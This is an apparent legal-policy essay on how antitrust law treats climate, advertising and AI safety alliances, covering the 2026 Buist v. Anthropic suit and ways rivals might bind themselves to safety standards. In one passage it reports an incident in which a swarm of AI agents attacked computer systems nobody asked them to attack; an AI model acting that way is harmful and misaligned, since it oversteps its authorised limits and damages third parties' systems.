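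On 15 May 2023, 23 Republican state attorneys general told the alliance's members in a letter that its requirements might break federal and state law. Insurers could choose to cut the emissions associated with their policies by 34–60% by 2030 or to work sector by sector, but the attorneys general focused mostly on the duty to have a target. They told insurers that under either option "you are required to pressure clients" in polluting industries to change their practices (Kentucky Attorney General, 2023). They also demanded the insurers' communications with the alliance.

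Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, had already left on 31 March. It cited "material antitrust risks" because the members held so much of the insurance market, but it stayed in a similar alliance of asset owners, whose members held a smaller share of their market. The letter sped up the departures, and S&P Global counted more than a dozen within three weeks. Federal antitrust enforcers had not taken a position on such alliances at the time. S&P Global reported that when Swiss Re left, a spokesperson for the alliance declined to comment "on the individual independent actions of its members".

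The evidence that antitrust law caused all these departures is weaker than their timing suggests. Of the 15 insurers that had left by early June, only Munich Re had publicly explained why, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Some may have been glad of an excuse to drop a costly promise, and insurers with large American businesses had political reasons not to antagonise 23 states. Munich Re's decision to stay in the asset owners' alliance is better evidence that antitrust law mattered, because a company that only wanted to escape its climate commitments would probably have left both alliances.

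In July 2023, the insurance alliance dropped its requirement to set or publish targets, but the United Nations still closed it in April 2024 and set up a discussion forum in its place. The closure is a poor test of whether voluntary targets protect an organisation, because most of the large members had left before the targets became voluntary. It does suggest that a body that waits for a legal threat before softening its rules may have no members left to benefit.

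The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had a similar end. The six largest American banks left in December 2024 and January 2025, around the time Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The remaining members voted in April 2025 to loosen the alliance's climate requirements, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. In October, the members voted to stop operating as a membership organisation and to leave the alliance's guidance on setting targets as a published recommendation that any bank could use. Antitrust was one of several pressures. State attorneys general had been investigating the American banks since 2022, but the political climate had also changed, and some banks wanted to lend more to oil and gas companies.

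### What the court made of public commitments

No court ruled on whether the insurers or the banks had made an unlawful agreement. The nearest thing to a ruling came in *Texas v. BlackRock*. Thirteen states accused BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest fund managers, of agreeing to use their shares in nine coal companies to make them cut coal production. Together, the three held about 8% to 34% of each company. The states relied heavily on two climate initiatives, Net Zero Asset Managers, which all three had joined, and Climate Action 100+, which BlackRock and State Street had joined.

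In August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle allowed the antitrust claims to proceed (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss*, 2025). But he rejected the states' argument that joining the initiatives was direct evidence of an agreement, because a firm that signs a public pledge makes a commitment to the public and not necessarily to the other signatories. This reasoning helps AI companies that have made public safety pledges, though only to a limited extent.

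The judge then found enough circumstantial evidence of an agreement, though he called it "a close call". BlackRock and Vanguard had joined Net Zero Asset Managers on the same day, and State Street had joined a few weeks later. All three then publicly supported its aims, and either voted against coal company directors or pressed the companies' managers directly. A pledge that did not prove an agreement by itself could therefore help to prove one when combined with the firms' later actions.

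Judge Kernodle also found several plus factors. The most surprising was the firms' shared belief that they ought to fight climate change, which he counted as a motive to conspire. The Ninth Circuit gave a common motive very little weight in the guitar makers' case, but that decision binds judges in California, not Texas. AI developers that have warned the public about catastrophic risks have put a moral motive on record, and the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments did so together. Those companies would at least have an innocent explanation for the timing, since governments had organised the summit.

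The fund managers argued that the initiatives were ordinary trade associations. They relied on the decision in favour of the American Petroleum Institute, whose standards left manufacturers free to sell equipment without its monogram. The judge saw two differences: the climate initiatives asked their members for commitments, and their goals threatened the whole coal industry rather than products that fell below a standard. The first difference would not apply to a body that only makes recommendations. The Forum's position is less clear because of its membership conditions, although a duty to publish safety guidelines is very different from a duty to reduce the supply of coal.

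The firms had also said publicly that they would continue to act independently, in line with their duties to clients. Judge Kernodle said that the scope of their commitments was a disputed question of fact, which he did not have to resolve before the parties had exchanged evidence. Such statements may persuade a jury, but their main weakness as protection is that they cannot be relied on to prevent years of litigation before trial.

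Vanguard settled before trial in February 2026, agreeing to pay $29.5 million while denying that it had done anything unlawful. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, it will not urge companies to cut their carbon emissions for five years. It will also stay out of any organisation that requires members to make climate commitments, or that only advocates specific targets for output or emissions. The second restriction goes well beyond what the judge had held, since it applies even to a group whose members promise nothing. BlackRock and State Street continued to litigate. In March they asked the judge to remove claims based on purchases of electricity, arguing that the buyers were too far removed from the coal market, and the states opposed the request in April, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

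Texas also put pressure on BlackRock without using antitrust law. It put BlackRock on a list of companies it accused of boycotting energy firms, and state funds withdrew billions of dollars. The state took BlackRock off the list in June 2025, after the company had left Net Zero Asset Managers and stepped back from Climate Action 100+, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas allows state agency investment in BlackRock* (2025). BlackRock nevertheless remained a defendant in the states' lawsuit. Minerva Analytics notes that the states also sued State Street, even though it had quit Climate Action 100+ some months earlier.

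### The advertisers' alliance

The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association based in Brussels, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media in 2019 to give advertisers a common vocabulary for harmful content. The alliance's standards defined categories such as terrorism and hate speech, described content on which no advert should appear, and graded less extreme content by risk. The alliance presented them as voluntary and left each advertiser to decide where to spend its money.

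Many large companies stopped or reduced their advertising on Twitter, now called X, after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. In August 2024, its owner, X Corp., sued the federation and several advertisers, alleging that they had used the alliance to organise a boycott rather than deciding separately. Two days later, the alliance announced that it would halt its activities because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

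Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in March 2026 because X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). She wrote that the only harm X had asserted was that "its customers collectively chose X’s competitors over X", as quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that represented Tyson Foods. The dismissal was with prejudice, so X could not refile the claims against Tyson. But the ruling was based on the kind of harm X had suffered, so it does not establish that voluntary standards keep advertisers' decisions independent.

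The alliance had shut down 19 months before the federation won in court. Despite that win, the federation agreed not to revive the alliance or set up anything similar when it and X settled what remained of their dispute in July 2026, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*. Rumble, a video company, also lost a similar suit, but the judge left it free to try again, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

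The FTC used a merger review to obtain restrictions without proving a boycott. In June 2025, it allowed Omnicom, one of the largest advertising groups, to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that Omnicom did not join with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. The FTC made the consent order final that September. Individual clients can still tell Omnicom where to place their own adverts, so the order preserves the usual distinction between joint and separate decisions. Omnicom accepted the order to complete a deal worth about $13.5 billion, and no judge had to decide whether advertising agencies had conspired. AI companies seeking approval for an acquisition could face similar terms.

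### Legal defence and practical protection

Voluntary wording has been more useful for helping firms win cases than for sparing them investigations, expense and pressure to leave the organisation. The insurance alliance came under that pressure even though nobody brought a case against it. The advertisers' alliance was defunct long before its founder won in court, and Vanguard paid $29.5 million over claims that the judge had said the states might never be able to prove.

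The advertisers' alliance said it had run out of money when it closed, but the insurers Munich Re and Swiss Re could easily have paid for lawyers. The hotels and Yardi fought for years because the software was valuable to them, whereas an insurer could leave its alliance, keep its climate policy and lose very little. When it left, Swiss Re said its commitment to its sustainability strategy had not changed.

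Departures can also lead to more departures. Suppose an alliance has 30 members that share legal costs of $30 million, and each considers its membership worth $1.5 million. Each pays $1 million and has reason to stay. If 12 members leave for other reasons, the remaining 18 have to pay about $1.67 million each, more than membership is worth to them. The alliance then collapses even though most members would have preferred to keep it and nobody has shown that it broke the law. Members that leave remain liable for what they did while they belonged, as State Street found, but they avoid adding to that liability.

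Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a reason to stay that the insurers lacked, because a member that left would lose the information its competitors share about attacks on their models. But the Forum has only six members, and if two or three of the largest left, the recommendations of the rest would no longer represent the industry.

The climate alliances and the advertisers also had determined political opponents. Republican officials objected to both the groups' aims and their methods, and the federal agencies supported the states in *Texas v. BlackRock*. An AI safety body might attract no attention if its recommendations annoyed nobody in office, but it can't count on this for long. State attorneys general are elected separately from the federal government and from one another, and an unpopular recommendation could offend any of them.

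None of the disputes closely resembles one over a recommendation on safety testing. The software cases concerned prices, which are central to competition, and even there the courts objected more to shared data and suspected agreements than to the advice itself. A body that recommends a test for biological risks should therefore be in a stronger position than RealPage, provided it does not circulate its members' confidential plans.

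AI developers sued by their own customers could not expect to win on Judge Boyle's reasoning in favour of the advertisers. X was a seller complaining that buyers had gone elsewhere. An AI developer's customers would be complaining that sellers had withheld a product or raised its price, a kind of harm that antitrust law has always recognised.

The facts of *Texas v. BlackRock* are further from safety testing, but a joint delay by AI developers could carry more legal risk than the case suggests. Judge Kernodle declined to apply the per se rule because the fund managers do not compete with one another to sell coal, and because nobody had brought such a case before. AI developers that agreed to hold back their models would be restricting their own products, so they could not use the fund managers' argument for a more lenient test.

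## The 2026 lawsuit over AI companies' pledges to slow down

In September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to hold back their products. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a harder test of whether the companies acted independently than a dispute over a testing brief would be, because it concerns how fast competitors improve their products. Senior employees at several AI developers had also already acknowledged strong pressure not to slow down alone. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the agreement remains an allegation.

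### From the July statement to the complaint

In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

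Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he was also concerned about a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training.

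Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's, whatever its rivals did. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, however, would need coordination among AI companies in democratic countries. Amodei warned that some forms of this coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. He also wanted governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

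His competitors answered within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also commit to independent evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed publicly.

Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. On 15 September, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, told Bloomberg that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). By then, President Trump had rejected the idea of slowing down. The subscribers filed their complaint in the federal court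 for the Northern District of California on 18 September, six days after the essay.

### What the subscribers allege

The plaintiffs say the four companies made a horizontal agreement (one between direct competitors) to improve their products more slowly. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other executives' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's interview was the confirmation. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses.

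The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei would not have asked for a waiver unless he understood that the conduct was legally risky, and that the companies showed their intent by going ahead without one. But they do not claim that the executives invented their safety concerns. Outside the case, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) is more critical and calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

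The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to the companies replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut". A court could therefore accept everything Amodei wrote about the dangers of AI and still rule for the plaintiffs, because the case depends on whether the companies decided together to slow down.

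The government has used a similar theory before. In 1969, the Justice Department accused America's four largest car makers and their trade association of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the accusation. The alleged agreement held back a safety improvement, whereas Amodei wanted to slow AI so that safety could catch up. But both complaints alleged that rivals had agreed to stop competing to improve their products, which can hurt customers even if prices stay the same.

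The subscribers say a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less than they would be under full competition. They want to represent every paying user of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini in the country, and are seeking treble damages and an injunction. A loss of just $1 a month for each of ten million subscribers would total $120 million a year, or $360 million in damages after trebling. The plaintiffs would have trouble proving even that loss, because they would need to show how good the models would have become without a slowdown and what the improvement would have been worth to an ordinary user.

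### The companies' best defence

Executives can agree with an essay without agreeing to do anything. Neither Altman nor Musk named a model, a date or a rate of progress in his reply. Altman's only specific promise was to bring in evaluators, which Anthropic had already committed to do without asking for anything in return. Copying a rival's published policy is conscious parallelism, and letting outsiders inspect a laboratory does not in itself delay a product.

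The companies can also cite the judge in *Texas v. BlackRock*, who did not accept public pledges as direct evidence of an agreement. The AI executives did not even sign a common pledge. Amodei had said that coordinating on pace would need government support, which the president had refused to give. On this reading, the companies discussed a plan that could not yet go ahead.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence consists of requests to the government. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, competitors do not violate antitrust law by jointly petitioning the government, even for a law that would harm their rivals. The doctrine covers the July statement's appeal for government support and probably Amodei's request for a waiver, but not a private agreement that the companies carry out while they wait for an answer. Judges may also admit evidence of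 petitioning to show what the parties intended, so the companies might have to explain a request to a jury even if they are not liable for making it.

The inference from the waiver request is weak. A company may ask whether something is legal because it intends to do it only if it is, and if courts treated every such question as a confession, lawyers would tell their clients not to ask. The plaintiffs also combine the views of two people who disagreed. Amodei thought certain conversations needed a waiver, while Altman thought the work could begin without one. They may have had different conversations in mind, or read the law differently. Altman's remark would be much more damaging if he had first agreed with Amodei that a waiver was necessary.

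Finally, the companies can argue that nobody has shown a slowdown. This defense is stronger against the claim for damages than against the claim that they broke the law. Section 1 forbids the agreement itself, so the government can win a case against competitors who never carried out their plan. Private plaintiffs seeking damages must prove that the agreement injured them, which is difficult when they sue within a week. For an injunction, they need only show that the agreement threatens to injure them.

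### The subscribers' best reply

The subscribers can answer that a conspiracy does not need detailed terms. In *Interstate Circuit*, it was enough that the film distributors knowingly joined a plan that depended on all of them. Amodei published such a plan when he called for industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and the other executives endorsed his essay without publicly rejecting that part.

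The plaintiffs' best evidence of motive is Amodei's statement in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Together with the July statement, this suggests that slowing down would put any one company at a large commercial disadvantage unless the others did the same. A slowdown by all of them would therefore be a plus factor. But the same facts may equally explain why no company had slowed down, so they support the plaintiffs only if there was a slowdown or a promise of one.

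Lehane's interview may matter more than any of the posts, because it lets the plaintiffs say that three of the companies had been talking privately for weeks before the posts appeared. Otherwise they would have only four executives expressing similar opinions on a subject that everyone in their industry was discussing. The companies will reply that competitors may meet to discuss safety, just as the guitar makers could meet at their trade association. But the plaintiffs in the guitar makers' case could not point to an executive who had publicly called for a joint limit on competition.

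Nobody outside the talks knows what the companies discussed. If they compared methods of testing models and shared reports of security incidents, the talks were similar to the Frontier Model Forum's ordinary work. If they discussed when to release their next models or how much computing power to use in training, the lawsuit would be much stronger, however cautious the executives were in public. The plaintiffs cannot demand records of the talks unless their complaint, which relies only on public facts, meets the *Twombly* pleading standard.

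The posts alone would probably not be enough, but together with the talks they make a close case, at least against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The claim against SpaceXAI is considerably weaker, because Lehane did not name it as a participant in the talks and Musk's three words could mean only that he shared Amodei's fears. California's new pleading rule is unlikely to help, since this is a Sherman Act claim in federal court.

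### Invitations to collude

If the judge finds that Amodei made an offer but nobody accepted it, the subscribers would lose under Section 1. The FTC could still investigate, because it has long treated an invitation to collude as a violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, even if the rival ignores it. The commission reasons that such an invitation does not benefit customers, and that waiting for proof of acceptance would let too many conspiracies go undetected.

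In a February 2008 conference call with investors, U-Haul's chairman, Edward Shoen, said that the truck-rental company had raised its rates for one-way rentals and would keep them up for a while to see whether its competitor Budget followed. He indicated that he would accept a small difference in price, but that U-Haul would cut its rates again if Budget did not come close to matching them. The FTC alleged that this was an invitation to collude, that Shoen knew Budget would be listening, and that he had earlier told U-Haul managers to contact Budget directly. It did not allege that Budget had accepted. U-Haul settled in 2010 without admitting a violation and promised not to make such invitations.

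Companies need to tell investors about their plans, so the FTC has looked at whether a company disclosed more than necessary. It had brought a similar case in 2006 against Valassis, one of only two publishers of the coupon booklets that came with American Sunday newspapers. On a call with analysts, Valassis's chief executive had detailed the prices it would offer its rival's customers and how it would respond if the rival kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The FTC alleged that investors didn't need much of this detail, but that it gave the rival what it needed to end a price war. Valassis also settled.

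These cases are less of a threat than a Section 1 lawsuit. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, and it normally asks for an order against future invitations, not damages. Most of the cases ended in settlements, so judges have seldom tested the commission's theory. But some states have consumer protection laws modelled on the FTC Act that allow private lawsuits. After the U-Haul settlement, a customer sued under the Massachusetts law, and in 2012 the federal appeals court in Boston let her case proceed. She did not have to show Budget had agreed to anything, because she claimed U-Haul's own price increase, made as part of the invitation, had cost her money.

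### Pledges that depend on rivals

An AI company that says "we will if they will" about a costly safeguard risks doing what U-Haul did. For example, a developer might announce that it will delay its next model by two months if two named competitors delay theirs. The announcement would specify a restriction on output, how long it would last, which competitors it was addressed to, and a condition that only they could meet. The FTC could object before either competitor replied. If both replied that they would also wait, the subscribers' lawyers would have the kind of offer and acceptance that they are trying to establish from the posts in *Buist*.

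Amodei's essay differs greatly from that announcement. He did not say how long anyone should wait or promise that Anthropic would slow down if OpenAI did, and he addressed much of his argument to governments. The part about evaluators was unconditional. The part about limiting the rate of progress looks more like an invitation, because he asked competitors to coordinate on it and told them why they would not lose commercially. But he also said this would need government support, which makes it harder to read as a proposal for a private deal.

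The companies' published safety frameworks raise a subtler problem. Section 1 lets a developer adopt a safeguard and drop it if no rival follows. U-Haul had the same kind of plan for its prices, and the FTC objected because U-Haul had told its competitor about the plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also told their competitors about such plans, through the escape clauses in their frameworks.

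An FTC case over these clauses would still be difficult. Customers and governments need to know when a company might weaken its protections, whereas investors did not need to know how large a price gap U-Haul would tolerate. A company that hid the condition would mislead people who relied on its safety policy. The clauses also don't offer specific terms to a named competitor. They would become riskier if a company added a deadline, or if it privately told the other members of an industry body that it was about to invoke its clause.

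Conditional pledges therefore carry the most antitrust risk where they would be most useful, when a developer would accept a delay only if its rivals did too. A developer that states this position honestly also tells its rivals what they would have to do. It could lower the risk by promising instead to wait until an outside evaluator has finished testing the model, which does not depend on a competitor's decision, but then it must be willing to wait while others go ahead. Or it could ask the government to make everybody wait, and promise nothing until it does.

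Anthropic has since combined these two approaches. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes the company's own measures as "voluntary and unilateral" and proposes a law requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei now summarises the coordination step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. The new wording would suit a defendant in an antitrust case, but there is also a political explanation. By then, the White House had endorsed steps similar to his proposal on evaluators.

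The November essay also gives a better explanation of how safety practices could spread without an agreement. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Rivals that respond to this pressure are competing for staff, which antitrust law encourages. Competition for staff is a plausible reason for several laboratories to admit outside evaluators within a few months of one another, but a less convincing reason for them all to delay a model, because a company that refuses to wait may lose a few recruits but gain its rivals' customers.

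## When rivals may bind themselves to a safety standard

If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a contract to have outside evaluators test every new model before release, they would have made an agreement, but Section 1 forbids only agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The third premise of the argument for recommending, that a binding safety commitment between rivals would carry serious legal risk, is therefore mostly wrong about promises to test products, though it is right about promises to hold them back.

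### Safety as a defence

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to justifying a restraint on competition by pointing to public safety. The society's members included about 12,000 consulting engineers, who worked on projects such as bridges, offices and factories. Its code of ethics forbade members to quote a price while a client was still choosing an engineer. If a client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to try to change the client's mind and, if that failed, withdraw. When the government sued in 1972, the society replied that engineers who competed on price would cut corners on testing and calculation, making some structures dangerous.

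The trial judge made no finding on whether price competition had led to bad engineering, and the Supreme Court held that none was necessary. Under the rule of reason, a court asks how an agreement affects competition, and defendants can't defend it by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The Court called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, since badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people.

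AI developers who agreed to slow down would be tempted to make much the same argument. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute. Karpf agrees with the warning, which may well be true, but a court following the engineers' case would not consider whether it is.

Suppose that holding back a model for two months would cost its customers $100 million in lost use but prevent an expected $2 billion in damage to the public, including $30 million to those customers. A regulator would compare the $2 billion with the $100 million and order the delay. In an antitrust case, a court would ignore the $1.97 billion in damage to other people. It might count the $30 million, but only if the companies could show that waiting gave their customers a better product.

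The decision still leaves room for many safety rules. The Court accepted that ethical norms can promote competition, and said the society could ask the trial court to permit a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids. A common safety test could help customers compare AI models, much as honest bids help clients compare engineers, because few customers can tell from each company's own figures which model is safer. Justice Blackmun wrote separately in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* to keep some flexibility for professions with a long history of regulating themselves, which AI developers lack. The ruling also left each engineer free to refuse to bid. *The United States Supreme Court Decision* (1980), an article for specialists in aerial mapping, stresses that the ruling only stopped the society from forbidding bids.

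Lower courts have sometimes taken a generous view of what benefits competition. In 1991, the Justice Department sued the Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for agreeing to award financial aid only according to need and to match their offers to the same student. Only MIT went to trial. In 1993, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia said the trial judge should have considered whether the agreement improved education by making student bodies more diverse and gave poorer students more choice. AI developers could try a similar argument if their agreement led to a product that customers wanted and could not otherwise buy, such as a model reliable enough for hospitals. The argument would be weak if they had agreed to a delay that mostly benefited people other than their customers.

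A court can also restrict what a body may recommend after it loses such a case. The injunction against the engineers' society barred it from issuing any official opinion, policy statement or guideline stating or implying that competitive bidding was unethical. The society objected on free speech grounds, but the Supreme Court upheld the injunction as a reasonable way to undo the effects of the violation. If an AI safety body bound its members to a delay, a court might therefore forbid it from even recommending one.

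### When an agreement holds safety back

The engineers restricted competition on price in the name of safety, but in 1969 the Justice Department accused car makers of restricting competition on a safeguard itself, pollution controls. The government had encouraged the companies to work together on exhaust fumes, which caused about 60% of the country's air pollution according to Time's *Autos*. In 1955, they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls royalty-free. This let every company use the best device that any of them invented, but it also meant that no company could gain much of an advantage by inventing one.

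In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government's charge covered the development and installation of pollution controls and the purchase of patents from outsiders. The government also alleged that the companies had agreed to install new devices only on a common date. In 1964, the companies told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved devices made by other firms, and the car makers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

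The case never went to trial, so it is uncertain how much the alleged agreement delayed cleaner cars. Officials had considered criminal charges but decided against them, as the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader recounts in *Smelly Business*. In a later group of private lawsuits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay.

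The settlement took effect on 29 October 1969, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Modified Final Judgment*. It prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information about emissions technology and from taking joint positions before regulators on emissions and safety standards. In 1981, a judge withdrew approval for ending these restrictions because the Justice Department had not followed the required procedure, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). A similar order against members of the Frontier Model Forum could stop them from warning one another about attacks on their models.

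A binding AI safety standard could go wrong in the same way. If developers promise to introduce a safeguard together, they all have to wait for the slowest. If they promise to share every safety invention for free, none can win customers by inventing a better one. A standard is easier to defend if it sets a minimum that any member may exceed or adopt early. Members should also stay free to buy safeguards from outsiders, which the saw makers allegedly agreed not to do.

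### Five commitments, from least to most risky

No court has ruled on a binding safety agreement between AI developers, so the ranking below is a judgement based on cases from other industries. It assumes that the members have a large market share and make the promise directly to one another.

| Commitment | What each member gives up | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Common incident format | Its own way of writing up accidents | Very low |
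| Shared test protocol | Its own choice of testing method | Low |
| Duty to run tests before release | Some money and a few days or weeks | Low to moderate |
| Shared threshold that blocks release | The decision to sell a finished model | High |
| Cap on the pace of development | The freedom to improve faster than its rivals | Very high |

An incident format is a form with agreed headings, such as what the model did, which safeguard failed and how the company found out. Using the same form does not limit what companies sell. The antitrust risk comes from the information they enter, so the form should have no space for release dates, prices or customers' names.

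A test protocol sets out how to measure a danger, including which questions to ask the model, how many attempts to allow, and whether to switch off its safeguards first. Each developer still decides what to do about its score. The main risk is that the protocol unfairly disadvantages a competitor, for instance by requiring software that only one member sells. Under *Allied Tube*, the competitor could recover damages if its rivals had rigged the vote on the protocol.

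A duty to run tests is a restraint, because a member that would have released a model today has to wait for the results. A court would probably accept ten days of testing after months of training. But if the members promise to use the same outside evaluator, and it can test only one model a month, the duty becomes a quota. Six developers that each want to release three models a year would need 18 tests and could get only 12, so a third of the releases would have to wait. Members could avoid this by accepting any competent evaluator. They should also let each developer decide whether to release its model after seeing the results.

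Members that adopt a threshold that blocks release are agreeing not to sell a certain kind of product. A plaintiff would argue that this limits output and is unlawful per se. The members would ask for the rule of reason, arguing that the threshold addresses a specific danger, affects few models and stops applying once a model has adequate safeguards. Even if the court applied that rule, they would still have to overcome the Professional Engineers case, because most of the people they were protecting would not be customers. Their position would be better if a model that crossed the threshold needed extra safeguards that each developer chose for itself, since the companies could then compete to be the first to release a model safely.

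A cap on pace is riskier still because it applies to models that nobody has found to be dangerous. Rivals would be promising to improve their products more slowly, which is what the subscribers in *Buist* allege four companies did. Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows how to implement pacing. Developers might limit the computing power they use for training, the time between releases, or how much research they hand over to AI systems. A vague cap could be worse than a precise one because the members would have to keep consulting one another about whether they were complying.

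A single developer can lawfully limit its own pace of development. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit on self-improving AI that Amodei wants Congress to enact.

The third premise therefore holds for blocking thresholds and caps on pace, but not for incident formats, test protocols or most testing duties. An industry body that recommends a test instead of requiring it because its lawyers fear Section 1 is more cautious than the case law requires. The Frontier Model Forum already requires its members to have a safety review process that may delay a release, and that requirement is at least as demanding as a promise to run a particular test.

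### Statutes, letters and guidelines

A company that wants more certainty than a favourable reading of old cases can give may find it in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which extended a 1984 law on joint research. The Act requires courts to judge joint ventures under the rule of reason, even if the members have not notified the government. If they notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal fees. This limit, which MLCommons relies on, also applies to claims under state law.

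Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify, because the Act covers testing and the exchange of research information. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not help with a blocking threshold or a cap on pace. Just Security adds that the procedure suits formal contracts but is of little use to researchers at two companies who need to discuss a new danger quickly.

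The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives similar protection to organisations that write voluntary consensus standards. To qualify, an organisation must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and a way to appeal. A body run by six large developers would struggle to meet these conditions. The Act does not protect the companies that take part, so a plaintiff could still seek treble damages from them. Because the Act covers only voluntary standards, a body that made its standard binding on members might also lose the protection. This gives industry bodies another reason to recommend practices instead of requiring them.

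A business review letter from the Justice Department offers less protection against damages but can cover a wider range of conduct. Madhavi Singh writes in ProMarket, a competition policy site, that the department used these letters during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers work together on protective equipment and medicines. It aimed to answer those requests within seven days, so the usual wait of several months can be shortened. A letter makes a lawsuit by the federal government much less likely. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue, however, and the department normally publishes both the request and its reply, which gives them a description of the plan.

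General guidelines could spare companies from asking about each plan. The guidelines that the agencies withdrew in December 2024 included "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to harm competition. One covered groups with no more than 20% of the market. Another covered research ventures if at least three other independent groups were doing comparable work. Neither would have helped the Frontier Model Forum much, because its members include most of the leading American developers. The bigger loss is probably the agreed method that the guidelines gave lawyers for analysing a collaboration.

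New guidelines could cover AI safety directly. Several research organisations, including RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, asked for this in the agencies' 2026 inquiry, according to Just Security. The agencies set a precedent in April 2014, when they announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies still worried about private lawsuits and state law, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later.

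### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which they modeled on the cybersecurity exemption. The bill would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information and assistance about certain AI security risks, or when they agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks. It could therefore cover both a blocking threshold and a cap on pace. The risks include theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that make the other risks more likely. The exemption would apply to private lawsuits and state antitrust claims as well as federal ones.

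*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, calls the bill a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" and states that it explicitly prohibits price fixing, market allocation and boycotts. But in the bill, that prohibition applies only to the clause on sharing information. The clause on delays has no equivalent, perhaps because almost any joint delay limits supply and could look like a boycott.

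Before a joint delay, companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, so customers might never learn why a product was late. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove that they qualified for the exemption, or if their conduct was likely to increase the risks overall, as might happen if a pause let a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

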